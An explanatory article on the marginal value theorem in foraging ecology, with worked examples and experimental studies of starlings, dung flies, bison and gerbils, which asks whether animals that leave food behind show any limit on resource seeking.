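# When foraging animals stop: the marginal value theorem and whether it shows bounded resource seeking

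## Foraging, patches and the question of when to stop

Foraging is how animals find and obtain food. Food usually comes in patches, such as a berry bush or a stretch of lawn full of larvae, with little to eat in between, and a foraging animal usually leaves each patch while some food remains there. The standard account of when it should leave is the marginal value theorem, which the American ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. Under the theorem, the animal should leave when the rate at which it gains food in the patch has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat. Biologists have applied the theorem to birds, insects, plant roots and human hunter-gatherers. The behaviour also raises the question of whether an animal that walks away from food has gathered enough or is on its way to gather more elsewhere.

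Experimenters can measure this behaviour in the common starling. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, kept six wild-caught starlings in cages, each with a feeder that stood in for a patch. A bird worked the feeder by hopping on a perch, and each small helping of crumbs took more hops than the one before. The first helping came after one hop, the second after three hops in total, and the next ones after 7, 14, 28, 54 and 106. At any time the bird could quit and fly back and forth between two other perches, either five or 60 times, as chosen at random by a computer. These flights stood in for travel to a new patch, and once the bird had finished them, the feeder reset so that the next helping took one hop.

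The birds left even though the feeder would have given them more food after enough hops. After a short journey, a typical visit lasted for between one and four helpings, depending on the bird. After a long journey, the birds took slightly less than one helping more than after a short one.

Fullness is a poor explanation of when the first group of birds stopped eating. A starling that topped up its crop, the pouch where a bird holds swallowed food, to the same level at every visit would eat more after a long journey, because it would arrive emptier. Cuthill and colleagues tested this explanation with six other starlings, which had to hop five times for every helping and got nothing after the fifth helping. These birds usually took all five helpings and left at once, and the length of the journey made no difference to how often they did so. The rising number of hops needed for each helping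 is therefore a better explanation of what the first group did. But the birds that quit the feeder were flying back to more of the same food, so their leaving does not show whether they had had enough.

### The terms of the problem

In ecology, a patch is a place where food or some other resource is concentrated. Feeding depletes the patch, and this usually produces diminishing returns, meaning that each minute of feeding brings in less than the one before because the easy items go first. The gain function relates the total amount collected from a patch to the time spent in it. Its curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

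The marginal rate is how fast the forager is collecting at a given moment, which is the slope of the gain function. The average rate is total gain divided by total time over many patches. Total time includes travel time, which is the time between leaving one patch and starting to feed in the next. Residence time is how long the forager stays in a patch.

The starlings' feeder makes the difference between the rates easy to see. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hop takes one second, that eating takes no time, and that the journey to a fresh feeder always takes 10 seconds in one habitat and always takes 60 in another. The average rate then depends on how many helpings the bird takes before it leaves:

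| Helpings per visit | Seconds spent on the last helping | Helpings per minute, 10-second journey | Helpings per minute, 60-second journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 14 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 26 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 52 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The bird does best to leave after three helpings when the journey is short, and after five when it is long. In the first habitat, a fourth helping would take seven seconds. A bird that always leaves after three collects about 1.2 helpings in seven seconds, on average and with journeys included. Those 1.2 helpings are the opportunity cost of staying, meaning the value of the best thing the bird could do instead. The fourth helping is still good food, but the bird would collect more by spending that time elsewhere.

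In the first experiment, long and short journeys came in random order, so a starling would have done best to ignore the latest journey and stay in each patch for a time that suited the average journey. The birds instead adjusted their stay to the latest journey, and lost some food as a result.

### Where the theory came from

Foraging theory did not exist in 1965, according to Pianka (1988) in *This Week's Citation Classic*. Eric Pianka had just arrived at Princeton to work with the ecologist Robert MacArthur, and the two spent that autumn and winter discussing the benefits and drawbacks of different ways of feeding. They published their paper in *The American Naturalist* in 1966, back-to-back with one by J. M. Emlen on the same theme. Schoener, in *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology*, dates the field from these two papers. In Schoener's view, both newly proposed that animals choose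 prey as they do because evolution has given them a tendency to maximize the net energy they gain per unit of feeding time.

Both papers dealt mainly with diet. MacArthur and Pianka reasoned that an animal should be choosy when food is plentiful, because it will probably find something better in the time it would take to catch and handle a poor item. When food is scarce, they argued, it should accept almost anything. The patch problem applies the same opportunity-cost argument to places, with the forager leaving a poor location instead of passing over a poor item.

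Charnov worked on that problem in a doctoral thesis, finished at the University of Washington in 1973. *Optimal Foraging*, a book he wrote with Gordon Orians and dated the same year, traces the work to a "rather disorganized and poorly conceived" lecture that Orians gave to an ecology class in the winter of 1971. The lecture led to a small seminar that ran for two academic quarters and produced the basic models. Charnov was mainly responsible for the mathematics and Orians supplied more of the biology, but they wrote that neither could say where most of the ideas had started.

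The theorem appeared in print in 1976, the same year that Geoffrey Parker and R. A. Stuart independently published much the same result. One of its best-known applications is to mating in yellow dung flies. Males wait at fresh cowpats for females. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but the gain per minute falls, and every extra minute delays his search for the next mate. The model treats the female as the patch and the search as travel time. It predicted matings of about 40 minutes, and the observed average was about 36.

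Green, in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*, divides this history into a decade of development, up to about 1976, and a decade of testing that ended around 1986, after which interest declined. Interest has since revived in neuroscience. Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, describe the theorem as a cornerstone of optimal foraging theory and review the growing efforts to find its quantities in brain activity.

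### What an optimality model assumes

Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) noted in *Optimal foraging* that the early models all assume that an animal's fitness depends on how efficiently it forages, and that natural selection has produced animals that maximize this fitness. Efficiency is measured in some "currency", usually energy. The models addressed four problems: what to eat, which kind of patch to feed in, how to divide time among patches, and how to move. The marginal value theorem is an answer to the third problem.

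Any model of this kind is an optimality model with three parts, which Stephens (1990) sets out for the patch problem in *Foraging Theory*. The decision is what the animal controls, here its residence time in each type of patch. The currency is what the modeller assumes the animal maximizes, here its long-term average rate of net energy intake. The constraints are the limits within which it acts. The forager cannot search for a new patch while it feeds, it meets patches one after another at random, and each patch has a gain function that starts at zero, rises and eventually bends downwards. The forager also knows all these quantities in advance.

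Charnov's model makes the strong assumption that the forager is fully informed, and this forager leaves because the patch is getting worse. A forager that does not know how good the patch is when it arrives may also leave because a few minutes of poor luck have led it to conclude that the patch was never much good. Stephens credits this idea to work by Allan Oaten in 1977.

The choice of currency partly determines what a foraging model can show. A modeller who chooses the long-term rate of food intake assumes that more food per hour is always better, so the model cannot represent an animal having enough. When an animal's behaviour fits the model's prediction, this supports the assumption, but the model could not have predicted satiety.

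An animal doesn't need to do any arithmetic to behave this way. Stephens distinguishes the theorem's condition, that the marginal rate at leaving equals the average rate of the habitat, from a leaving rule that tells the animal to measure and compare the two rates. An animal might meet the condition, or come close to it, with a much simpler rule. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, list three that earlier researchers had proposed: leave after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a certain period without finding anything. A bird that leaves after 20 seconds without food may do nearly as well as one that knows the average rate of its habitat, provided that evolution or learning has set the 20 seconds appropriately. Grima and colleagues say that the theorem addresses the evolutionary "why"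 of behaviour but not the mechanistic "how". Calling a starling a rate maximizer therefore means that its behaviour makes its average rate as high as possible, whatever mental process produces that behaviour.

Stephens and Green disagree about the word "optimal". Stephens thinks it unfortunate because readers may take it to mean that there is a single best way to forage. Green prefers to keep it, arguing that the theory is used to find the best strategies and compare others with them.

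### Three scales of stopping

An animal can stop gathering in several senses, and evidence about one of them may be no evidence at all about another.

The smallest scale of stopping is leaving a patch, which the marginal value theorem covers and most experiments measure. An animal can do this hundreds of times a day, and it normally then travels to another patch.

A forager can also stop foraging altogether, either for a while or for the rest of the day. This is whole-activity stopping. Cuthill and colleagues watched three starlings from their second experiment and found that they spent 30–50% of their time on things other than eating and drinking, such as preening, singing and resting. One male sang for an average of 142 seconds after a short journey and 14 seconds after a long one. Three caged birds are a small sample, but the result is notable because the experimenters had designed the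 task so that the birds would need to work for most of the day to keep up their weight. The theorem has no bearing on this spare time, because it covers only time spent in patches and travelling between them. A starling that sings for half the morning could therefore satisfy it as well as one that never rests.

The largest scale is lifetime accumulation, where a limit would be a point beyond which an agent would gather no more however long it lived. Stopping every evening is not evidence of such a limit if the animal starts again every morning. The limit is also hard to test for in most animals. A starling burns most of what it eats and can carry little of the rest, so its small reserves may reflect the limits of its body rather than a limit on how much it would gather. Animals that hoard and people who save are better subjects.

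### Two readings of patch leaving

An animal that leaves food behind may have stopped at a margin, meaning that it could have gathered more but stopped because gathering more was no longer worthwhile. Or it may have left one source to gather from another, in which case its overall gathering has not slowed.

We can't tell them apart by the food left in the patch. In the worked example, when the journey is cut from 60 seconds to 10, the ideal bird leaves each feeder after three helpings instead of five. It would look more restrained to an observer at the feeder, but its intake over the whole habitat rises from 3.4 helpings a minute to 10.6. A forager with a fixed daily need would instead eat the same amount and finish earlier. The useful evidence is therefore what the animal does with the time it saves, and whether its total intake rises when food becomes easier to get.

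Guo and Hermundstad (2026) point out in *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* that the theorem assumes other patches are within easy reach, whereas a wild animal may not know whether another patch exists. Because the model lets the forager only feed or travel, leaving a patch always means heading for another one. An animal that fits the theorem closely is to that extent behaving like a forager that redirects its effort. The fit doesn't show what the animal would do if it had nowhere else to go, including whether it would stop altogether.

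The two readings have different implications for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, because those means are useful for almost any goal. If a capable optimizer stopped gathering at some margin with more still in reach, that would suggest the tendency has limits. An animal that leaves one bush for a fuller one would not suggest this, because it is still seeking food.

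## The marginal value theorem and what it maximizes

The marginal value theorem applies to a forager that visits one patch after another and can choose only how long to stay in each. In the simplest habitat, all the patches are alike and all the journeys take equally long. Let t be the residence time, T the travel time and F(t) the gain function. One journey plus one visit takes T + t and brings in F(t), so the average rate over many patches is

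R(t) = F(t) / (T + t)

The forager cannot change T or the shape of F, so it does best by choosing the t that makes R(t) as large as possible. At that point the slope of R is zero. The quotient rule of calculus gives this slope as

R′(t) = [F′(t)(T + t) − F(t)] / (T + t)²

where F′(t) is the slope of the gain function, which is the marginal rate. The slope of R is zero when the two terms in square brackets cancel out. If t∗ is the best residence time, then

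F′(t∗) = F(t∗) / (T + t∗)

This equation is the marginal value theorem for a habitat of identical patches. The left side is the marginal rate at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average rate, including travel time.

A student's average mark rises when the next mark is above it and falls when the next mark is below it. Likewise, another minute in the patch raises the forager's average as long as that minute brings in more than the average, and lowers it once it brings in less. The solution is a maximum because the expression in square brackets starts out positive, at T × F′(0), and then falls for as long as the gain curve bends downwards, so it can cross zero only once.

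### A worked example

Suppose that every patch holds 100 units of food, and that after t minutes the forager has collected

F(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10))

where e is about 2.718. This is one of two shapes that ecologists often use for the gain function, according to Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*. The forager starts at 10 units a minute, and its marginal rate drops by just under 10% every minute. It never quite empties the patch.

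The marginal rate is 10e^(−t/10). Putting this and F(t) into the theorem's equation, and writing u for t/10, gives

e^u = 1 + u + T/10

Trial and error on a calculator is enough to solve it. When the journey takes five minutes, u is about 0.858, so the forager should leave after about 8.6 minutes. By then it has taken 58% of the food, and its marginal and average rates are both 4.24 units a minute.

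The next table compares this with other residence times over a 480-minute day, still with five-minute journeys:

| Minutes in each patch | Share of the patch taken | Marginal rate at leaving | Average rate | Patches visited in a day | Units collected in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 7.41 | 3.24 | 60 | 1,555 |
| 5 | 39% | 6.07 | 3.93 | 48 | 1,890 |
| 8.6 | 58% | 4.24 | 4.24 | 35 | 2,035 |
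| 12 | 70% | 3.01 | 4.11 | 28 | 1,975 |
| 20 | 86% | 1.35 | 3.46 | 19 | 1,660 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.50 | 2.71 | 14 | 1,300 |

The forager that stays for 30 minutes leaves only 5% of the food in each patch, but it spends most of each visit collecting very little and ends the day with about 1,300 units from 14 patches. The forager that leaves after 8.6 minutes abandons 42 units in each of its 35 patches, or about 1,500 units in all, but it collects over 700 units more than the forager that stays longer.

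Leaving too early also reduces intake, as the first two rows show, but mistakes near the best time have little effect. A forager that stays for 12 minutes overstays by 40% and loses only about 3% of its intake.

### Longer and shorter journeys

Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, explains the solution with a diagram. Time is on the horizontal axis, food is on the vertical axis, and the gain function rises from the origin. The journey begins at a point on the time axis T minutes to the left of the origin. A straight line from this point to any point on the curve climbs by F(t) over a distance of T + t, so its slope is the average rate for that residence time. The steepest line that still reaches the curve therefore gives the highest average rate. This line is a tangent, meaning that it only just touches the curve, and it does so at the best time to leave. A tangent has the same slope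 as the curve at the point where they touch, so the marginal rate and the average rate are equal there.

In the example, the line starts five minutes to the left of the origin and touches the curve at 8.6 minutes. If the journey takes 20 minutes, the line starts further left, is shallower, and touches the curve at about 15 minutes. The forager then takes 78% of each patch but averages only 2.22 units a minute.

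| Travel time (minutes) | Best residence time (minutes) | Share of the patch taken | Average rate | Units collected in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 34% | 6.60 | 3,165 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 58% | 4.24 | 2,035 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 78% | 2.22 | 1,065 |
| 60 | 22.2 | 89% | 1.08 | 520 |

As travel time falls, the forager takes less from each patch but collects more overall. If each journey took six seconds, it would take only 13% of each patch and collect about 4,180 units a day. If travel took no time, it would stay in each patch for only an instant and collect 10 units a minute, the initial rate in a fresh patch.

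At the other extreme, there may be no other patch to go to. The travel time is then infinite and the average rate is zero. The marginal rate in this patch never quite reaches zero, so the forager never leaves.

The diagram works only when the patches are all alike and the length of the journey does not affect the gain function. The second condition fails if travel uses energy, because the net gain from a visit then depends on how far the forager came. Calcagno and colleagues proved without either restriction that, for smooth gain functions, a longer journey lengthens the best stay in every kind of patch the forager uses. Stephens notes that with some unusual gain functions the best stay doesn't change. One example is a patch that yields food at a steady rate and then stops, like the feeder that gave the second group of starlings five helpings. A forager should empty such a patch whatever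 the length of the journey, as those birds usually did.

The energy an animal uses while traveling can noticeably change the best stay. If travel and feeding use the same amount of energy per minute, subtracting that energy lowers every average rate equally, and the best stay remains 8.6 minutes. If travel uses two units more per minute than feeding, the best stay rises to about 10.4 minutes.

### What the forager maximizes

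Maximizing the average rate is easy to confuse with other goals that would lead to very different behaviour. A forager maximizing its total food from each patch would never leave, because F(t) keeps rising, while one maximizing food per minute of feeding would leave almost at once, because it gains food fastest when it first starts feeding in a patch.

Over a day of fixed length, the residence time that gives the highest average rate also gives the largest total. The same residence time would suit a forager that needed only 1,000 units and wanted to finish early. It would collect them in 236 minutes, compared with 368 if it stayed half an hour in each patch.

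However, the rate of intake is only a proxy for survival and offspring. Pyke explains that biologists rely on it because they can rarely measure how many offspring an animal produces at each rate. In Pyke's view, the proxy is quite reasonable for an animal that drinks nectar, which provides little besides energy, if the animal does nothing else while feeding and is in no danger. It is much less reasonable for animals whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. For an animal that only has to survive the night, avoiding a shortfall may matter more than a high average. The theorem's logic is the same in all these cases, but the evidence that the animal needs a high rate of intake is much stronger for some species than for others.

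### The assumptions

The model assumes that the forager can always find a fresh patch after the usual journey. Pyke adds that it also assumes the patches are clearly distinct and the forager never crosses its own path. In the worked example, the best forager uses 35 patches a day. If only 14 were within reach and none refilled, a forager that stayed 8.6 minutes in each would have visited them all after 190 minutes and collected only about 805 units. It would collect about 1,325 units if it instead spread its day over the 14 patches, staying about 29 minutes in each. The thorough forager in the first table, which seemed to waste its time, would be close to optimal here.

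Gains must also diminish. In most applications they diminish because the forager uses up the patch. Schlender, Rieger and Eggert (2025), in *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions*, apply the theorem to a German supermarket, which no single customer can empty. They argue that the gain function still flattens, because a shopper's money and carrying capacity run out and each further item is worth less once the important ones are in the basket. This stretches the theorem, which requires the gain function to start afresh at the next patch. A shopper with a full basket can unload it at home and start again, but a shopper who has bought everything on the list would gain little from a second supermarket. That shopper has a reason to stop altogether, because the need itself has diminished.

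The theorem's policy is optimal only if the statistics of the environment are stable and the forager has a good internal model of them, as Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*. When food comes more slowly than expected, a real animal has to judge whether this is bad luck or a sign that the habitat has changed.

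A smooth gain function is an idealization. A bird that eats insects catches them one at a time, so its gain function is flat between captures and its marginal rate is zero almost all the time. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the bird should leave at once. Ecologists usually avoid this problem by using the expected gain, averaged over many visits. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, objects that the average hides useful information. When some patches hold far more prey than others, a run of captures suggests that the patch is good and that the forager should stay.

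Green calculated how much this information raises the capture rate in one imaginary habitat, where prey were very unevenly spread over patches of two sizes. A forager that used its experience in each patch to decide when to leave could catch 8.07 prey per unit of time, while one that ignored this experience could catch only 4.60, or 43% less. Failing to adjust for patch size lowered the rate by only about 1%. Allan Oaten's model, which produced these figures, still predicts longer stays when journeys between patches are longer. But it doesn't in general predict that the forager will leave all patches at the same capture rate.

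The model leaves out danger as well as satiation. Under the theorem, a starving animal and one that has collected 2,000 units since dawn should leave the patch at the same time, whatever the risk of being eaten there. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, lists predators, hunger and other activities such as searching for mates among the factors the theorem omits, and models that include them can give different leaving times.

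### When every patch gets richer

Calcagno and colleagues found that whether a forager should stay longer when every patch has more food depends on how the patches improve. They measure a habitat's quality by the highest average rate of gain a forager can achieve in it, so an improvement is any change that raises this rate.

Suppose every patch in the example holds 200 units instead of 100, and the forager collects them in the same pattern over time. The average rate doubles to 8.48 units a minute, and the day's total rises to about 4,070 units. But the forager should still leave after 8.6 minutes, because both sides of the theorem's equation have doubled. Earlier researchers had noticed this for particular gain functions. Calcagno and colleagues proved for gain functions in general that, if the patches are identical and the travel time stays the same, multiplying all gains by a constant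 does not change the best length of stay.

Suppose instead that each patch holds 100 units but the forager can collect them twice as fast. The best stay falls to 5.7 minutes, although the forager now takes 68% of the patch. If the journeys also took half as long, everything would happen at twice the speed, so the forager would stay 4.3 minutes, half the original time, and take 58% as before. Charnov and Parker suggested this second pattern in 1995 from an approximation, and it fitted their data on how long dung flies mate. Calcagno and colleagues showed that it holds exactly when the patches are identical.

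Pyke predicts shorter stays in richer habitats by imagining the gain curve tilting upwards around the origin. The two examples show that this prediction is too broad, because stays can shorten when patches yield their food faster, but not when patches simply hold proportionally more food.

Shorter journeys help the forager less than richer patches do. Having 10% more food in every patch raises its average rate of food intake by 10%, while making journeys 10% shorter raises that rate by only about 4%, because the forager spends 37% of its time travelling.

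### Unequal patches

Most habitats contain good and bad patches. The theorem compares the marginal rate in each patch with a single average rate for the whole habitat, which is the average gain per patch divided by the average time per patch, including travel. Common patches count for more in both the average gain and the average time. The forager should leave every patch it uses at the same marginal rate and skip any patch that starts below that rate.

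Suppose half the patches in the example still hold 100 units, the other half now hold 200, and every journey takes five minutes. The highest possible average rate is 6.66 units a minute. To achieve it, the forager stays 11 minutes in each 200-unit patch and takes 133 units, and stays 4.1 minutes in each 100-unit patch and takes 33. When all the patches held 100 units, it stayed more than twice as long in each 100-unit patch and took 58.

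The forager leaves the 100-unit patch sooner, even though the patch hasn't changed, because the richer habitat raises the average rate and the patch's marginal rate takes less time to fall to it. Calcagno and colleagues proved that improving one type of patch always shortens the best stay in every other type that the forager uses. They describe this as a strong prediction because it doesn't depend on the shape of the gain functions.

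The average patch can be a poor guide to how long a forager should stay in such a habitat. Patches here hold 150 units on average, and if each held exactly that much, the forager should stay 8.6 minutes in each. Its actual stays average about 7.5 minutes. Calcagno and colleagues found that when patches differ only in how much food they contain, the variation makes the forager leave sooner on average.

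In this habitat the forager stays longer in the better patches. Calcagno and colleagues showed that the theorem does not predict this in general, though researchers have often tested it as if it did. Suppose that all patches hold 100 units of food, but the forager can collect it twice as fast in half of them. When journeys between patches take 20 minutes, it should stay 13.7 minutes in a slow patch and only 10.3 minutes in a fast one. The fast patch is better, and the forager takes more from it, 87 units compared with 75. But after such a long journey it is worth taking most of the food from either kind of patch, and the forager can do that sooner in a fast one.

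When the journeys take only five minutes, the order reverses, and the forager should stay 6.7 minutes in a fast patch and 6.5 in a slow one. For patches of this shape that differ only in speed, Calcagno and colleagues found that the best stay is longer in better patches if the forager takes less than about 63% of the food in every patch, and shorter if it takes more than that in every patch. Animals that stay longer in poor patches therefore don't necessarily contradict the theorem. A biologist needs to measure how the food runs out to know what the theorem predicts.

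### A threshold set by the habitat

The habitat determines when the forager in these examples walks away from food. It takes 58 units from a patch when journeys are short, 78 when they are long, and 33 when better patches lie nearby. The rate of return at which it leaves varies just as widely. So although the forager seems to have a limit, that limit is not a fixed amount of food or rate of return, and it would move whenever the habitat changed.

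An animal with a fixed limit for each patch would behave differently. Suppose it always left after taking 58 units, the best policy in the original habitat. If every patch came to hold 200 units, it would reach its limit after 3.4 minutes and leave while the patch was still yielding 14 units a minute. It would collect 19% less over the day than a forager that still stayed 8.6 minutes.

Watching an animal in a single habitat may not be enough to tell whether it is maximizing its rate of intake or seeking a fixed amount. Green reports that if all patches contain the same number of prey and the forager searches each one at random, leaving after a certain number of captures works better than leaving after a fixed time or after a certain period without success. An observer could easily mistake a forager following this rule for one that wants only, say, six insects. But the best number depends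 on the travel time between patches, and a rate maximizer would raise it if the patches were further apart. A useful experiment therefore changes something outside the patch, such as the travel time or the quality of other patches, and checks whether the animal changes how much it takes.

The theorem's forager may even skip a full patch. If half the patches held 400 units and the rest held 100, its best average rate would be 12.7 units a minute. An untouched 100-unit patch yields only 10 units a minute at first, so the forager should skip all of them. If the richer patches then disappeared and travel between patches still took five minutes, it should go back to taking 58 units from each 100-unit patch.

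## Models in which foraging itself comes to an end

In the marginal value theorem, a forager leaves a patch only to go to another one, so a model in which foraging ends has to include something besides the rate of gain. The simplest addition is a fixed requirement. In 1971 the ecologist Thomas Schoener contrasted energy maximizers with time minimizers. An energy maximizer benefits from every extra unit of food, so it gathers as much as it can in the time it has. Norberg (2021) writes in *To minimize foraging time, use high-efficiency, energy-expensive search and capture methods* that energy maximizers use their surplus to gain weight, build up stores or reproduce. A time minimizer benefits from food only up to a fixed quota, and it tries to meet that quota as quickly as possible so that it can stop foraging and use the remaining time for other things.

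### One leaving rule for both

Minimizing daily foraging time and maximizing the net rate of energy gain lead to the same behaviour inside a patch, because a forager gathers a fixed amount of energy soonest when its average rate of gain is as high as possible. Norberg therefore treats the two goals as equivalent.

In the original habitat of 100-unit patches and five-minute journeys, a quota forager that needs 500 units a day should leave each patch after 8.6 minutes, just as a rate maximizer should. At 4.24 units a minute, it finishes in about 118 minutes and rests for the remaining 362. Its first eight visits bring in 461 units, and it behaves differently only in the ninth patch, which it leaves after about five minutes because it has met its quota. Someone who watched it for only the first hour and a half could not distinguish it from an animal that would keep foraging until dark.

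The same goes for how hard an animal works. Norberg describes a Dutch study of kestrels, which can hunt either from a perch or in flight. Hunting in flight used eight times as much energy, but it brought in 11 times as much net energy per unit of time in winter and 30 times in summer. Flight made up 19% of the kestrels' hunting time in winter and 32% in summer, and Norberg interprets the change as a move towards minimizing time. But an energy maximizer would also hunt in flight more when its advantage over perch hunting was larger, so the kestrels' effort fits either goal.

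All this assumes that the quota forager has a reason to hurry. In *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*, Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) point out that an animal with a modest requirement can meet it in many ways. In the example, the quota forager could stay in each patch for anywhere from 36 seconds to an hour and a half and still have its 500 units by the end of the day. The best choice depends on other drawbacks of foraging. Danger, for instance, may favour finishing quickly, or feeding more slowly if a hurried animal is less watchful. An animal that follows the theorem closely therefore probably has some use for its time, though not necessarily getting more food.

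The two foragers differ in what they do over the whole day, and the difference is clearest when the habitat changes:

| Habitat | Best stay in a patch, both foragers (minutes) | Rate maximizer: units a day | Rate maximizer: minutes foraging | Quota forager: units a day | Quota forager: minutes foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 2,035 | 480 | 500 | 118 |
| Every patch twice as rich | 8.6 | 4,070 | 480 | 500 | 59 |
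| Journeys of one minute | 4.2 | 3,165 | 480 | 500 | 76 |
| Only 240 minutes of daylight | 8.6 | 1,020 | 240 | 500 | 118 |

When every patch doubles in richness, the rate maximizer forages for just as long and gets more food, whereas the quota forager collects the same amount of food and has more free time.

Foraging all day is weaker evidence about whether an animal has a quota than stopping early is. If the quota forager needed 2,500 units instead of 500, it could not gather them in the original habitat. It would forage for all 480 minutes and collect 2,035 units, just like the rate maximizer. Its limit would show only in the richer habitat, where it would stop after 295 minutes. Field ecologists also look at how animals divide their time. For example, *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling*, a study of muskoxen, describes how each foraging goal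 should affect their activity in summer and in winter.

### When digestion sets the limit

An animal may also stop because its gut can absorb no more that day. Ydenberg and colleagues model a forager that has to stop feeding either when time runs out or when its intake reaches this ceiling. If time runs out first, the forager does best to maximize its net rate of gain. If it reaches the ceiling first, its total intake is the same whatever it does, and it can improve its position only by spending less energy on the way. Its net gain for the day is

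G = K(1 − c/b)

where K is the ceiling, b is the rate at which it takes in energy and c is the rate at which it spends energy while foraging. The forager should therefore maximize b/c, the energy gained per unit of energy spent, which ecologists call efficiency.

An animal with a limit on its daily intake may do best to overstay, remaining in each patch longer than the stay that gives the highest net rate. Suppose that feeding uses one unit a minute more than resting, that travel uses three more, and that the animal can absorb 1,000 units a day. The stay with the highest net rate is 10.4 minutes, as before. The most efficient stay is 13.5 minutes, because longer stays mean fewer journeys, and travel uses the most energy per minute. The efficient forager takes 250 minutes to reach its ceiling instead of 238, but it ends the day with a net gain of 615 units instead of 607.

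A limit on digestion can also separate Schoener's two goals much more sharply. *Foraging strategies of subarctic wood bison*, by Bergman, Fryxell and colleagues, reports an example in bison grazing on sedge. Bison can eat tall, dense sedge faster, but they digest it less well. From feeding trials, the researchers calculated that a bison would gain the most energy per day by grazing patches with only 10 grams of sedge per square metre, but would meet its needs in the least time by grazing patches with 279 grams. They then mowed sedge at different times to create patches with different amounts of it. The bison avoided patches with less than 120 grams per square metre and strongly preferred those with 156 and 219, especially 219.

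Bergman and colleagues concluded that the bison were minimizing time. The predictions for time minimizers and energy maximizers differ so much that modest errors in the model would hardly affect this conclusion. It rests mainly on which patches the bison chose, though the researchers add that it agrees with other studies' figures for the daily grazing time of free-ranging bison. The bison passed up energy they could have gained by grazing longer, which an energy maximizer would not do.

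### Brown's quitting rule

A quota and a full gut both end foraging at a fixed amount. The ecologist Joel Brown proposed a more flexible stopping point. Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, argued that an animal behaving optimally quits a patch when

harvest rate = metabolic cost + predation cost + missed opportunity cost

All four terms are in energy per minute. The harvest rate at this point is called the quitting harvest rate. The metabolic cost is the energy the animal burns by foraging. The predation cost is the food per minute that would just compensate the animal for the danger of feeding there. The missed opportunity cost is the value, also in food per minute, of what the animal could do instead of staying, whether feeding elsewhere, looking for a mate or looking after its body.

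Suppose an animal is already in one of the 100-unit patches, and its metabolic cost is 1 unit a minute, its predation cost 2 and its missed opportunity cost 4. Feeding is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than 7 units a minute. The rate starts at 10 and falls to 7 after about 3.6 minutes, so the animal leaves with 70% of the food still there. If the three costs totaled more than 10, it would stay out of every patch, however close.

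Nonacs notes that Brown's model rests on the theorem's assumptions and makes the same predictions when there is no danger and nothing to do but visit more patches. Under those conditions, the animal in the example would leave a patch when its intake fell to 4.24 units a minute, the average rate for the habitat.

Brown's rule gives the point at which an animal leaves a patch, but what it does next depends on which opportunity it was missing. Suppose the metabolic cost of 1 and the predation cost of 2 also apply while it travels. A full round of travelling and feeding then yields a net gain of at most 4.24 − 3 = 1.24 units a minute. If nothing else the animal could do is worth that much, it leaves each patch when its intake falls to 4.24 units a minute and heads for the next one. If resting is worth 4 units a minute, it stops feeding when its intake falls to 7 and rests. The same equation therefore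 covers both moving to another patch and ceasing to forage.

### How a full stomach raises the costs

The predation and missed opportunity costs depend on how much the animal needs food. The predation cost can be written as

P = (chance of being killed per minute × future offspring lost by dying) / (future offspring gained from one more unit of food)

Suppose the danger of feeding for a minute reduces an animal's expected offspring by one part in 100,000, and a unit of food increases them by one part in 200,000. The animal then needs 2 units of food a minute to offset the danger. If it is so well fed that another unit adds only one part in 400,000, it needs 4. As each unit becomes worth less, the animal also needs more food to make up for missing time to rest or sing. The metabolic cost doesn't change, because it is already an amount of energy. Brown (1999), in *Vigilance, patch use and habitat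 selection*, accordingly predicts that the quitting harvest rate rises when predators are more common or more lethal, and falls when energy is more valuable to the forager.

These rising costs produce a forager somewhere between Schoener's two types. Suppose that the metabolic cost is zero, that danger and missed rest together cost 1 unit a minute at dawn, and that the value of food halves with every 500 units the animal gathers. Measured in food, the combined cost then doubles with every 500 units, reaching 2 units a minute after 500 and 4 after 1,000. Foraging yields at best 4.24 units a minute, so the animal stops for the day when the cost reaches that rate, after gathering about 1,040 units in 246 minutes.

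If every patch doubles in richness, foraging yields 8.48 units a minute. The animal now forages until the value of food has halved again, stopping at about 1,540 units after only 182 minutes, so it gains both food and free time. An ecologist could wrongly conclude from the higher intake that the animal had no limit, or from the shorter foraging time that it had a fixed quota.

A better habitat can lengthen the foraging day. This animal would forage for 195 minutes in a poor habitat where it earned 1.5 units a minute, and for 250 minutes if the rate rose to 2. At 1 unit a minute or less, it wouldn't forage at all. Similarly, in the last phase of a model by Brown and colleagues of how prey and predators respond to each other, food has become so scarce that both become inactive.

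Gerbils behave much like this intermediate forager. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, Kotler (1997) gave gerbils in a large outdoor aviary extra seeds in petri dishes and exposed the animals to barn owls. With the extra food, the gerbils gathered more in total, spent less time foraging and left more seeds behind in the experimental patches. A forager with a strict quota would not have gathered more, and one that wanted as much food as possible would not have cut its foraging time. The owls also made the gerbils leave more seeds behind. Gerbils that had received extra food reacted more strongly to owls the following night, as expected if food had become less valuable to them. Kotler concluded that, of the four models tested, Brown's fitted the results best.

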